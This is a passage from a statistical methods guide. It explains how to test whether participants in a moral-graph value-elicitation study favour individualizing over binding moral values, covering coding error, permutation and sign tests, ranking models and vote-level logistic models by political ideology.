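When we subtract one card's expected label from the other's, the first e cancels. Each edge keeps (1 − 2e) of its true value on average, and so does the total:

expected D = (1 − 2e) × true D

With 15% error, the drift count D falls to 70% of its true value on average. In the invented graph with 21 edges one way and 9 the other, it would fall from 12 to 8.4. With 50% error, the labels are random and D averages zero.

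The coders' agreement gives an estimate of how much coding error shrinks D. If two coders err independently at rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². PABAK is then (1 − 2e)², and its square root is the share of D that remains. At 15% error, the coders agree on 74.5% of cards and PABAK is 0.49, so the measured D is 0.7 times its true value.

Using more coders helps a lot. If three coders each make independent errors on 15% of cards, the majority is wrong on only about 6%, and 88% of the drift count remains on average. A particular set of errors could still distort the result more than the average suggests. D sums over cards, weighting each by its arrows in minus its arrows out, so a single mistake on a card with many arrows could change it considerably.

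GPT-4 writes the cards in the language of therapy, with lists of feelings, moments of openness and opportunities for growth. Even the "Religious Adherence" card refers to *feelings* of loyalty. A coder could easily mistake this warm tone for care and so assign too many values to that foundation.

A general lean toward care among coders wouldn't necessarily create a drift. Suppose they mistake 25% of binding cards for individualizing ones and 5% of individualizing cards for binding ones. The lean cancels out because it affects both ends of the arrows equally, but the errors still reduce the expected net count of arrows from binding to individualizing values to 70% of the true one, because the two error rates add up to 30%.

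Coding errors can create false drift if coders mistake winning cards for care more often than losing ones. Winning cards may sound more therapeutic because GPT-4 writes stories in which people discover what really matters to them, and pairs the cards to fit. For example, if 40 edges each join two binding cards, the true drift is zero. But if coders mistake 25% of the winning cards for care and only 10% of the losing ones, the expected drift count is 40 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 6.

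Miscoding cards that belong under "none of these" can also create a false drift, by making a real movement away from authority look like a movement toward care. Suppose 20 arrows run from binding cards to uncoded ones such as "Igniting Curiosity", and 8 run the other way. If coders mistake a quarter of the uncoded cards for care, they add five arrows toward care and two away from it, a false drift of three arrows.

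High agreement doesn't rule out either problem, because coders who all respond to the same warm tone will agree with each other. A better check is to have someone rewrite each card in a plain tone, keeping its content, and give the two versions to different coders. For example, "Feelings of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles" might become "being loyal to one's religion and receiving its blessings". If coders assign care to 30% of the original cards but only 18% of the plain ones, the tone accounts for the difference, and the researcher should use the plain versions to calculate D.

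## Testing whether edges run one way more than chance allows

Once coders have labelled the cards, the quickest test for drift is the *sign test*. It calculates how often fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the directions of the edges between binding and individualizing cards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 edges cross between the groups and 12 of them run toward the individualizing card. Fifteen coin tosses can come out in 32,768 ways, and 576 of those have at least 12 heads. Just as many have at least 12 tails, so the p-value is 1,152/32,768, or 0.035. Reversing just one of the 12 edges would raise the p-value to 0.12, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

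These p-values are *two-sided*, so they count uneven splits in either direction. A *one-sided* p-value counts only splits toward the individualizing cards and is half as large here. Using one is fair only if the researcher committed to that direction before seeing the data.

### Why edges that share a card aren't separate coin tosses

The sign test assumes that edges are independent, but edges that share a card usually aren't, because raters who find a card wise in one story will probably find it wise in another.

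Suppose all 15 crossing edges touch one of three popular individualizing cards, five edges each. Suppose also that each card is equally likely to win all five of its comparisons or lose all five, depending on how appealing it is, and that its appeal is unrelated to its foundation. This setup has no drift. Yet a quarter of the time all three cards will win or all three will lose, and the sign test will then give a p-value of 0.00006, because it treats the 15 edges as independent when there are only three independent outcomes.

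Researchers who study pairs of countries have the same problem. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) gives the example of a new leader whose arrival changes one country's relations with all the others. An analysis that treats each change as separate evidence counts one event many times. In the paper's simulations, every unit had a hidden trait that affected all its pairs, and methods that ignored the overlap between pairs grossly understated the uncertainty.

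Their own correction adds a term for every two pairs that have a member in common, and it worked well with 50 to 100 units. The 2023 trial's 85 cards fall within that range, but its graph has only 100 edges out of 3,570 possible pairs, whereas the simulations included every pair. Dekker and Krause (2026), in *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression*, also warn that this kind of estimate can be much too small in small networks, and sometimes negative. They recommend shuffling instead. In their simulated networks of 20 to 100 members, up to 96% of the time a conventional test found effects that didn't exist, while a suitable shuffle kept false positives near the intended rate. The cause of the problem is the same for arrows, but their networks recorded counts, such as the number of messages between two people, so the figures don't carry over directly.

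### The drift count, card by card

To see how shuffling would work on a moral graph, it helps to add up the drift count in a different way. MacKay, Johnson and Sansom (2020), in *How directed is a directed network?*, define a node's *imbalance* as the arrows into it minus the arrows out of it. If every card in the graph is either binding or individualizing, then:

D = sum of (arrows in − arrows out) over all individualizing cards

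An arrow from a binding card to an individualizing one adds 1 to this sum, and an arrow the other way subtracts 1. An arrow between two individualizing cards adds 1 at its head and subtracts 1 at its tail, so it cancels out. An arrow between two binding cards does not affect the sum. Cards with no foundation code would make the sum differ from D, because an arrow from one of them to an individualizing card would add 1 to the sum but nothing to D. The researcher should remove those cards before calculating the imbalances.

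An invented graph with four binding cards (B1 to B4) and four individualizing ones (I1 to I4) has these ten edges:

B1→I1, B2→I1, B3→I1, B4→I1, B1→I2, B2→I3, B3→I2, I4→B4, I2→I1, I3→I1

| Card | Arrows in | Arrows out | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| I2 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| I3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| B2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| B3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| B4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

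Eight edges cross between the groups, seven toward the individualizing card and one away from it, so D is 6. The imbalances of the four individualizing cards also add up to 6, but they show what D alone does not, that I1 contributes 6 and the other three cards together contribute 0.

The one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 9/256, or 0.035, because 9 of the 256 possible outcomes of eight coin tosses have at least seven heads. By this test alone, the drift would be significant.

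### Choosing what to shuffle

A null model randomizes one feature of the graph and keeps the rest fixed. Hobson, Silk and colleagues (2020), in *A guide to choosing and implementing reference models for social network analysis*, prefer the term "reference model" because the fixed parts can still contain a lot of structure. They compare choosing what to randomize to designing a controlled experiment. Randomizing different features tests different hypotheses, and some of those hypotheses are not about drift.

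One option is to keep the same pairs of cards and flip the direction of each edge at random. *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks* (De Bacco, Larremore and Moore, 2017) uses this null model to test whether a network has any hierarchy. For D, it is equivalent to the sign test, because a crossing edge still crosses after a flip and D depends only on the directions of the eight crossing edges. Ten thousand simulations would therefore still give a p-value of about 0.035. Both tests also assume that raters would choose either direction equally often by chance, which may be false because GPT-4 had already proposed a direction for each story.

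A better method is to keep every arrow in place and randomly reassign the eight foundation codes, four binding and four individualizing, among the cards. This *permutation test* checks whether the individualizing cards hold winning positions more often than four randomly chosen cards would. A card's arrows all stay with it when its code changes, so a popular card like I1, which has six arrows, counts as one card and not as six independent results.

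There are 70 ways to choose which four cards get the individualizing label, and the identity makes it easy to calculate D for each. To reach 6, the four must include I1, because without it the highest possible total is 0. The other three must then have imbalances that add up to at least 0. Only three sets of cards qualify:

- I1, I2, I3 and B4, with a D of 7
- I1, I2, I3 and I4, the real labelling, with a D of 6
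- I1, I2, B4 and I4, with a D of 6

The p-value is 3/70, or 0.043. It's close to the sign test's 0.035, but that is partly luck, because the two null models expect different amounts of variation. With n individualizing cards, m binding cards and N = n + m, the variance of D under shuffling is:

variance = n × m / (N × (N − 1)) × sum of squared imbalances

The squared imbalances add up to 50, and 36 of that comes from I1. The standard deviation of D is therefore 3.8, compared with 2.8 for eight coin tosses. In a larger graph with a few very popular cards, the gap could be much wider.

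Both p-values are one-sided. If the researcher hadn't predicted the direction, they would double to 0.070 and 0.086, and neither would be significant.

A real graph has too many labellings to list. With 20 binding and 30 individualizing cards, there are about 47 trillion, so researchers usually draw several thousand at random. To get the p-value from 9,999 shuffles, they count the shuffles with a D at least as large as the observed one, add one for the real labelling, and divide by 10,000.

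Researchers who use the permutation test still need to look at individual cards, because with so few cards, deleting one can make the drift look overwhelming or make it disappear. Deleting I1 leaves four crossing edges, three of which run toward the individualizing card. The sign test then gives 0.31 and the permutation test gives 9/35, or 0.26. If the researcher deletes I4 instead, all seven remaining crossing edges run toward the individualizing card, and the sign test gives 0.008.

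I1's arrows may be correct, but one wise card that happens to be about care is weak evidence that people judge care wiser than loyalty in general. A researcher should delete each card in turn, report the range of results, and name any card that the conclusion depends on.

#### Shuffling within scenarios

The test may need to shuffle codes only within each scenario. Hobson and colleagues illustrate why with an imaginary species that forages in subgroups, each made up mostly of animals with the same nose colour. Members seem to prefer friendly contact with others of their own colour, but this preference disappears when the researchers shuffle contacts only within subgroups.

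In a moral graph, the scenarios could serve as the subgroups. In another invented example, a homework scenario has four individualizing cards, three of which have an arrow to the fourth. An abortion scenario has three binding cards and three individualizing cards, with an arrow from each binding card to a different individualizing card. D is 3, all from the abortion scenario. If labels can move between scenarios, 20 of the 120 labellings reach a D of 3, so the p-value is 0.17. If labels must stay within their scenarios, the homework labels can't change, and only 1 of the 20 labellings of the abortion cards reaches 3, so the p-value is 0.05.

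The homework scenario has no binding cards, so it can't provide evidence about drift. Shuffling across scenarios still lets its lopsided card add noise to the comparison, which can make the p-value too large. The p-value can also be too small if the scenario with both kinds of card has the largest imbalances. Shuffling within scenarios is therefore safer, as long as each scenario has enough cards of both kinds.

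Some cards may belong to more than one scenario. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mixture of cards from the scenario they had chosen and from other scenarios, and asked which would be wise to apply in the chosen one. Participants picked cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time and cards from their own 38.2% of the time. A card with edges in two scenarios should carry the same label in both, so the researcher would have to shuffle such cards as a separate group.

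#### Rewiring the arrows

Network researchers often use a null model that rewires the graph while keeping the number of arrows into and out of each node the same. They pick two arrows and swap their heads, so that a→b and c→d become a→d and c→b, and repeat this many times. *Unbiased degree-preserving randomisation of directed binary networks* (2011) gives a procedure that avoids sampling some graphs more often than others.

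This null model can't test for drift, because D depends only on the imbalances and rewiring leaves every imbalance unchanged. D is therefore 6 in every rewired version of the invented graph, and the p-value is 1. For example, if B1→I2 and I4→B4 swap heads, they become B1→B4 and I4→I2. Before the swap, seven edges cross toward individualizing cards and one crosses back. After it, six cross toward them and none cross back, so the difference is still 6. Someone who didn't notice this would conclude from any data that the graph had no drift.

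An approximate version could mislead even more, because D would seem to vary. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) distinguishes exact swapping from a common method that builds a random graph, then deletes self-links and merges duplicate links. This cleaning changes how many links some nodes have, so in a moral graph D would vary only because the cleaning had removed arrows. Fosdick (2016), in *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*, analysed three datasets under many versions of this null model and found that the conclusions differed substantially.

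Rewiring can still help test whether crossing edges are unusually common given how often each card wins and loses. But the result would mostly reflect which cards GPT-4 paired.

#### What a small p-value from shuffling means

A permutation test of the codes can also reject its null hypothesis for a reason other than drift. Dekker and Krause distinguish a strong null hypothesis, under which two things are completely unrelated, from a weak one, under which the effect of interest is zero. Shuffling gives an exact test of the strong null, but researchers almost always care about the weak one.

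Individualizing cards might be no wiser than binding cards on average but vary more, with some winning nearly every comparison and others losing nearly every one. The codes would then be related to the arrows even though there was no drift. If individualizing cards were also the smaller group, the permutation test would report a drift too often. A common remedy is to divide D by an estimate of its standard error, in the real graph and in every shuffled one, and compare those ratios. Dekker and Krause report that *Asymptotic theory of the quadratic assignment procedure for dyadic data analysis* (Shi and Ding, 2024) proves that this kind of scaling controls false positives in linear models of large networks. A graph with 85 cards may be too small to rely on this result, so a researcher should at least check whether imbalances vary more in one group than in the other.

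A researcher could easily run several null models and several measures of drift, then publish only the most striking result. Hobson and colleagues point out that every additional measure adds another hypothesis and another chance of a false positive. The sensible course is to name one main test in advance, such as D with codes shuffled within scenarios, and to treat the rest as checks on it.

### Rankings of the whole graph

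D does not count indirect routes between foundations. For example, an arrow runs from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". Suppose raters had also judged some care card wiser than "Igniting Curiosity". The two arrows together would lead from authority to care, but neither would count toward D if coders gave the curiosity card no foundation. A ranking of all the cards would reflect the connection, because it would place the care card above the curiosity card, and both above the discipline card.

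PageRank is the natural ranking to try, since Klingefjord and colleagues use it to choose the winning values. The researcher compares the average score of the individualizing cards with that of the binding cards, then shuffles the codes as before. But De Bacco and colleagues note that PageRank and similar methods tend to give high scores to a few important nodes and say little about the others. They offer an alternative called SpringRank, which treats each arrow as a spring that tries to hold one node exactly one unit above the other. It finds the heights that put the least total strain on the springs. For a moral graph, with the wiser card on top, that means minimizing:

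sum over all edges of (height of wiser card − height of other card − 1)²

MacKay and colleagues arrived at almost the same formula from the study of food webs, where plants have low levels and predators high ones, as *Fitness-Based Growth of Directed Networks with Hierarchy* (2024) points out. For the invented graph, the two methods give these results, with the lowest SpringRank height set to zero:

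| Card | PageRank score | SpringRank height |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| I2 | 0.12 | 1.50 |
| I3 | 0.09 | 1.33 |
| B4 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| B1 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| B3 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| B2 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| I4 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The individualizing cards have higher averages on both measures. Their mean height is 1.21, compared with 0.79 for the binding cards. However, 13 of the 70 labellings give the individualizing cards at least as large a share of the PageRank scores as the actual labelling does, and 15 give them at least as high a mean height. The p-values are therefore 0.19 and 0.21, far from significant.

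SpringRank gives a weaker result than D because I1's height doesn't keep rising with each additional win. I1 contributes six points to D and I2 contributes one, but I1 is only half a unit higher than I2. The individualizing card I4 ends up at the bottom because it lost to a binding card that lost to I1. A researcher who finds a significant D but no clear difference in height should suspect that a few popular cards are responsible.

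#### Is there any ranking to find?

Before interpreting heights, the researcher needs to know whether the graph has a meaningful order. MacKay and colleagues measure this by the average rise in height along an arrow, which is 1 if every arrow rises by exactly one unit and 0 if the arrows have no overall direction. The invented graph scores 0.92. But the measure doesn't use the foundation codes, so a graph could score just as high if its arrows ran from specific cards to general ones and its binding and individualizing cards were spread evenly from top to bottom.

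De Bacco and colleagues test for an order by modeling edges as springs, flipping edges at random, and checking whether the springs are under less strain in the real network than in the flipped ones. Academic hiring networks passed easily, but a network of dominance among Asian elephants failed, with a p-value above 0.4, even though another ranking method had put the elephants in an appealing order with few exceptions.

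The trial's moral graph would be hard to test this way because it has so few edges. In a graph with no loops, SpringRank can fit all the arrows perfectly whichever way they point, so flipping them doesn't change the fit. Connecting 85 cards takes at least 84 edges. If the trial's cards form one connected graph, only 16 of its 100 edges are left to create loops and provide a check on whether the order is consistent.

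The same arithmetic applies to the claim by Klingefjord and colleagues that their participants produced a coherent graph with only one small cycle. A cycle is a set of arrows that leads from a card back to itself. If the graph contained 16 separate triangles and coin tosses set the direction of every arrow, only about four would be cycles. Longer loops would be even less likely to form a cycle. A single cycle is still fewer than chance would produce in that case, but it's weaker evidence of coherence than it sounds.

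#### What cycles do to the test

Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the edges of that cycle when they aggregated the graph. They expect cycles on questions where one side's gain is the other's loss, and suggest settling such questions by a vote or giving different people different models.

Leaving out a cycle can't change D, because each card in the cycle has one arrow in and one arrow out, which adds nothing to any imbalance. But it can change the result of the sign test. If two of the 15 crossing edges in the first example belong to a cycle, one in each direction, leaving out the cycle makes the split 11 to 2 instead of 12 to 3 and lowers the two-sided p-value from 0.035 to 0.022. The drift looks stronger because the researcher has discarded evidence of disagreement, so it's better to run the test on all the edges.

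*HodgeRank*, a method that Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, measures how much a graph's cycles undermine its ranking. It splits the comparisons into a part that fits a single ranking and a part that only goes round in circles. Suppose that Guidance beats Obedience by 5 votes, Empathy beats Guidance by 3, and Obedience beats Empathy by 1 (all invented). Going round the cycle, the margins add up to 9, an average of 3 per arrow. HodgeRank subtracts that average from each margin:

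| Comparison | Margin | Circular part | Part that fits a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience → Guidance | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Guidance → Empathy | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Empathy → Obedience | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The ranking puts Guidance and Empathy level, two points above Obedience. But the squared margins add up to 35, and the circular part accounts for 27 of that, or 77%. The ranking is therefore not very trustworthy, and an ordinary list of scores would not show this.

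HodgeRank also separates inconsistencies within triangles from those that appear only around longer loops. Jiang and colleagues explain that if most of the inconsistency is within triangles, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable, but the order of items far apart can still be trusted. That would help a drift test. People might disagree about whether one card on compassion is wiser than another and still agree that both are wiser than a card on obedience. But the trial's graph has only 16 or so loops, which would be little data for separating the two kinds of inconsistency. HodgeRank also needs the votes for each pair, since edges alone don't show the size of a margin.

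Another check groups and orders the cards without using their foundation codes. *Ordering Stochastic Block Models via prior transitivity* (2026) presents a model that sorts the nodes of a directed network into groups and puts the groups in order. The researcher could then use the codes to see whether the lower groups contain mostly binding cards. The model improved predictions in four of six real networks, but forcing groups into an order sometimes made predictions worse. If that happened with a moral graph, it would be a warning that the graph may have no natural order, and therefore no top groups where individualizing cards could be concentrated.

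### Graded codes

So far, each card has been wholly binding or wholly individualizing. If coders give mixed cards a partial score, the same identity holds in a more general form. Let x be 0 for a purely binding card, 1 for a purely individualizing one and something in between for a mixture. Then:

D = sum over all cards of x × (arrows in − arrows out)

The researcher can convert a score that runs from −1 to +1 into x by adding 1 and dividing by 2. The permutation test is the same, except that the researcher shuffles the scores instead of the two labels.

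Graded codes show how much the result can depend on how coders read one card. Suppose they decide that I1 is half about care and half about loyalty, and score it 0.5. Its contribution and D both fall from 6 to 3. There are now 280 ways to assign the scores, and 87 of them give a D of at least 3, so the p-value rises from 0.043 to 0.31 even though the arrows haven't changed. It would be worth having extra coders read the cards with the largest imbalances, without telling them why those cards were chosen.

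### Cards that win for other reasons

Even if shuffling gives a convincing result, individualizing cards may win because they have some other quality that raters like, not because they are about care or fairness. Farine and Carter (2021), in *Permutation tests for hypothesis testing with animal social network data*, warn that shuffling node labels works only if such nuisance effects haven't shaped the network.

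An obvious alternative explanation for a drift is that raters could prefer the more general card in each story, whatever its foundation. A card about considering everyone's needs can apply almost anywhere, unlike one about honouring a particular religious teaching. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise other methods of collecting values for letting vague statements rank highest, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." They designed values cards to be more specific, but some cards will still be more general than others.

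To check, the researcher can ask people who haven't seen the arrows to rate how general each card is, then shuffle the codes only among cards with similar ratings. Suppose that in the invented graph I1, I2, I3 and B4 are general, and I4, B1, B2 and B3 are specific. Each group has one card whose code differs from the other three, and that code can go on any of the four cards, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 labellings. Two of them reach a D of 6, for a p-value of 0.125. The average D across the 16 labellings is 3.5, whereas free shuffling gives an average of zero. We'd therefore expect more than half of the drift if raters simply preferred general cards.

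The quality of the writing could have the same effect, and so could the length of a card or the warmth of its tone. Sorting cards by all of these at once would leave hardly any to shuffle, so the researcher would need a regression instead:

log-odds that card j is judged wiser than card i = b × (xⱼ − xᵢ) + c × (gⱼ − gᵢ)

Here x is the card's foundation score and g is its generality, and further terms can cover the writing, length and tone. The coefficient b is the drift between two equally general cards. If b were 0.7, an individualizing card would be favored over an equally general binding card by odds of about 2 to 1.

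The researcher still can't use the standard p-value for b, because the edges share cards. Shuffling the foundation scores isn't enough either, since that would also destroy their link with generality. Dekker and Krause recommend a method that avoids this. For a moral graph, the researcher would predict each foundation score from the card's generality, then shuffle only the prediction errors among the cards. Their method is for counts, but they mention a similar one for yes-or-no outcomes that Potter published in 2005. Potter's method assumes independent observations.

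They also identify a situation, similar to this one, in which their method can go wrong. When a control variable is the difference between two members' own traits, such as two researchers' citation counts, all of a member's pairs share that member's trait. The false positive rate can then depart from its intended level, especially in large networks. The best solution is to include in the model each member's general tendency to send and receive links. In a moral graph, that would mean giving each card its own strength. If those strengths were completely free, they would leave nothing for the foundation scores to explain, so the model should treat them as random variation around what the card's code and other traits predict.

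Regression can't fix the problem of near-duplicate cards. Five cards that all express obedience in slightly different words will tend to lose for the same reason, but a shuffle treats them as five separate cards. Hart, Weiss and colleagues (2022) argue in *Common permutation methods in animal social network analysis* that the usual shuffles don't control for non-independence. The Meaning Alignment Institute's software reduces the problem by merging cards that match closely. A researcher could also group similar cards and check whether the result holds when each group counts as one card.

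Controlling for generality could remove some of the learning that the moral graph is supposed to record. In the graph, one value counts as wiser than another if it makes the other unnecessary, and a more general value is often better able to do that. If care really does cover more of what matters than obedience does, its generality is part of why it's wiser. How well a value is written gives nobody a reason to live by it, so the researcher should control for writing quality in the main analysis and report the drift both with and without the adjustment for generality.

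## Estimating the drift separately for liberal and conservative raters

A published edge merges everyone's votes, so estimating the drift separately for liberals and conservatives requires the individual votes. For each vote, the data must show who cast it, that person's politics, which two cards the story joined, which card came second, and how the person answered.

Comparing how often each side says yes isn't enough. Suppose raters judged stories in both directions, with these invented results:

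| | Accept stories that end in the individualizing card | Accept stories that end in the binding card |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 85% | 45% |
| Conservatives | 80% | 75% |

Conservatives accept most stories in either direction, while liberals reject more than half of the reversed ones, as the second column shows. If GPT-4 had written only stories that end in the individualizing card, the researcher would have seen only the first column, which looks like consensus.

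### A model of single votes

A logistic model can separate a general willingness to say yes from a preference for one direction:

log-odds of "yes, wiser" = a + c × R + b × S + d × R × S + u + v

R is the rater's ideology, 0 for a liberal and 1 for a conservative. S is the shift in the story, meaning the second card's foundation score minus the first card's. If scores run from 0 (purely binding) to 1 (purely individualizing), S is +1 for a story that goes all the way from binding to individualizing and −1 for its reverse. Mixed cards give fractions, and two cards of the same kind give 0. The other terms are:

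- a, the base rate of yes-saying: a liberal's log-odds of accepting a story with no shift.
- c, the difference between conservatives' base rate and liberals'.
- b, the drift among liberals: how much their log-odds rise for each unit of shift.
- d, the difference between the two drifts, so that the drift among conservatives is b + d.
- u, a random effect for the rater: some people say yes more readily than others on their side.
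- v, a random effect for the pair: some cards have so much in common that a move in either direction seems sensible.

A random effect is a quantity that varies from one rater or pair to the next around an average of zero. The model estimates how widely it varies. Without u, the model would treat three votes from one person as if they came from three people.

In the example, the log-odds of 85% are 1.73 and those of 45% are −0.20. The two kinds of story are two units of shift apart, so the liberal drift is half the difference between these log-odds, or 0.97. For conservatives, the log-odds are 1.39 and 1.10, and the drift is 0.14. The midpoints of each pair of log-odds are the base rates, 0.77 for liberals and 1.24 for conservatives. So a is 0.77, c is 0.48, b is 0.97 and d is −0.82.

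With yes-saying removed, liberals favour the individualizing card by odds of about 2.6 to 1 and conservatives by only 1.15 to 1. If every story had ended in the individualizing card, S would always have been 1, and the researcher could have estimated only the sum a + b for liberals. A high base rate with no drift would then have looked the same as a low base rate with a strong drift.

These figures are calculated directly from the percentages. A fitted model would give slightly larger ones, because its coefficients describe an individual rater, and averaging over raters with different base rates makes the drift look smaller. If u had a standard deviation of 1, the liberal drift would be about 1.1. The researcher should let this standard deviation differ between the sides, or the side with more varied raters will seem to have a weaker drift than it does.

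The pairs also need a second random effect, which the formula omits for simplicity. One care card may be much better than the loyalty card it is paired with, while another is no better, so the model should let the drift vary from pair to pair. Otherwise, we could mistake many votes on one lopsided pair for strong evidence about care and loyalty in general.

### The link to Bradley–Terry

The vote-level model is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank things that people compare two at a time. Each object has a worth, and the log-odds that one object beats another are the difference between their worths. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews extensions of the model, including one in which an object's worth depends on its measured traits. If a card's worth is b times its foundation score, the difference in worth between a story's two cards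 is the b × S term in the vote-level model. For liberals, the drift is therefore the difference in worth between a purely individualizing card and a purely binding one.

The basic model has no base rate, because only differences in worth matter. But an upgrade story is written as an argument for its second card. Sports statisticians add a term for home advantage because home teams win more often than their strength alone would predict. The base rate a is the equivalent advantage for the second card among liberals, and c allows that advantage to be larger or smaller among conservatives.

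A judge's traits can affect an ordinary paired comparison only by changing which object the judge favours. Cattelan's running example is a survey of 303 students in Vienna who compared six European universities. Students who spoke good French were more likely to choose Paris, and those who spoke good Italian were more likely to choose Milan. The coefficient d has the same form, with ideology in place of language skills and foundations in place of universities.

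The model also needs a separate strength for each card, as in the regression that controls for generality. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) analyses a model that combines a separate merit for every competitor with other influences on the result. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes a model in which each judge can value each object differently from the average judge. A moral graph with three votes per rater contains too little data to estimate any one person's tastes well, but the model can still estimate how much tastes vary between raters.

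In a Bradley–Terry model of matches, the visitors win whenever the home team loses. But when a ballot offers only "yes", "no" and "not sure", a "no" doesn't necessarily mean that the first value was wiser. If the ballot offers more precise answers, the researcher can order them from "less wise" through "unrelated" to "wiser" and fit a model with three outcomes.

For the Vienna students, a two-outcome model gave the London university a 66% chance of being preferred to the Paris one. When Cattelan allowed for "no preference", the estimates were 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for no preference. The ranking of universities stayed the same, but Cattelan warns that results can change when many people express no preference. The researcher should also check whether liberals or conservatives answer "not sure" more often, because leaving out those votes could make that group look more decided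 than it is.

### Whether one side says yes more often

Yes-saying would distort a comparison between liberals and conservatives if one side did it more. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* reports that political scientists often overlook yes-saying. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of attitudes to family and gender in Europe, cites earlier findings that older and less educated people do it more. Older Americans lean conservative, so conservative raters might accept more stories of every kind.

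The political scientist Seth Hill described a different pattern in an interview with IGCC, a research institute at the University of California. In his experiments with Molly Roberts, committed liberals and conservatives showed more yes-saying than independents, and the two researchers didn't fully understand why. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a reply to their work, traces a relationship in the original data to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. It concludes that attention checks don't fully solve the problem.

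A study of chatbots suggests that the two sides' base rates may be close. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate chatbot answers on 20 contested issues, including some answers that took one side, and scored approval from 0 to 1. Conservatives gave conservative answers 0.74 and liberal answers 0.47, an average of about 0.61. Liberals gave liberal answers 0.75 and conservative answers 0.48, an average of about 0.62. However, approving of an answer is a different task from judging whether someone became wiser.

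The model also assumes that yes-saying works like a home advantage, raising every rater's log-odds by some amount. It fails if a few people accept everything and the rest judge carefully. Suppose that careful raters on both sides accept 70% of stories toward the individualizing card and 40% of reversed ones, but that the sides contain different numbers of people who always say yes:

| | Always say yes | Accept toward individualizing | Accept reversed | Estimated drift |
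|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 10% | 73% | 46% | 0.58 |
| Conservatives | 50% | 85% | 70% | 0.44 |

The conservative drift looks weaker, although the careful raters on the two sides behave identically. A simple check is to compare each side's ratio of rejection rates instead. People who always say yes never reject anything, so they lower both rates by the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged. Liberals here reject 27% of stories toward the individualizing card and 54% of reversed ones, and conservatives reject 15% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.5 for both.

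In the first example, by contrast, the ratio is 15 to 55 (0.27) for liberals and 20 to 25 (0.80) for conservatives. Conservatives saying yes regardless of the question couldn't produce that gap, however many did so.

### When the two sides judge different stories

Raters in the 2023 trial chose their own scenario and saw stories close to their own value. A conservative who had spoken about faith would probably have seen stories about faith, and a liberal who had spoken about autonomy would probably have seen different ones. The difference between conservative and liberal votes could therefore come from the stories rather than the raters.

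In an invented example with two pairs of cards, raters on both sides accept 90% of stories that go from discipline to compassion, but only 40% of those that go from faith to fairness. They accept half of the reversed stories in either pair. Four out of five liberals judge the first pair and the rest judge the second, while conservatives split the other way. Pooled across the pairs, liberals then accept 80% of stories toward the individualizing card, and conservatives accept 50%. The researcher would report a drift of 0.69 for liberals and none for conservatives, even though the two sides agree about each pair.

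People shown stories close to their own value may also defend that value. Someone who has just spent ten minutes describing a value may not like a story in which a character outgrows it. If conservatives more often saw their own value as the one outgrown, and liberals more often saw theirs as the one that replaced it, each side would be defending what it had just said, and the result would look like a partisan drift.

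Random assignment solves both problems. Participants could still choose a scenario for the interview, but the software would randomly select the stories they judge from all the scenarios, as well as the direction of each story. Stray and colleagues used a similar design, giving each participant four randomly chosen issues and one random answer on each, without revealing which model had written it. Liberals and conservatives therefore judged the same mix of answers, apart from chance differences. The drawback for a moral graph is that more raters would judge stories about situations they know little about, which Klingefjord and colleagues tried to avoid by matching stories to raters' concerns.

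The researcher can then compare liberals and conservatives within each pair. If liberals accept the move from discipline to compassion more often than conservatives do, the story can't be the reason, because both groups read the same one. This comparison requires several votes from each side on every story. Stray and colleagues collected about 19 ratings per answer. Ali, Zhao and colleagues' study of feedback from Americans and Germans, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, also assigned material at random but averaged only 3.1 raters per item, so many items can't have had enough raters from each side for a useful comparison.

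#### Using votes from a trial without random assignment

For the votes from the 2023 trial, the researcher should replace the random effect for each pair with a separate constant for each story. A random effect assumes that a pair's general appeal is unrelated to who judges it, and the trial's method of choosing stories makes that unlikely. With separate constants, only stories that both sides judged contribute to the comparison.

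If each story exists in only one direction, its constant absorbs everything that liberals and conservatives have in common, including any drift they share. The researcher can still estimate d, provided the shift varies from story to story, but not b. They might learn that the conservative drift is 0.8 below the liberal one, but not whether conservatives drift at all.

Even then, the raters of a given story aren't typical of their side. The liberals who saw a story about religious duty were those whose own values were close to it, so they may be more religious than most liberals. Comparing them with religious conservatives would make the two sides look more alike than they are.

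### Party, ideology or foundation scores

The Meaning Alignment Institute balanced its sample by political affiliation, so party may be the only political measure available for the trial. For a new study, self-placed ideology is better, because the claim under test is about liberals and conservatives, and people join or leave parties for many reasons besides ideology. American surveys usually offer seven options, from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative".

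The researcher has to decide where each side begins. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) groups people who call themselves "slightly liberal" or "slightly conservative" with moderates in the centre. The groups left on either side are smaller and more committed, which will tend to increase the difference between them. Coding R from 0 to 1 in equal steps across all seven points avoids the choice, but assumes that the drift changes by the same amount at each step. A reasonable plan is to use the full scale for the main test, then check that assumption by estimating a separate drift for each of the seven groups.

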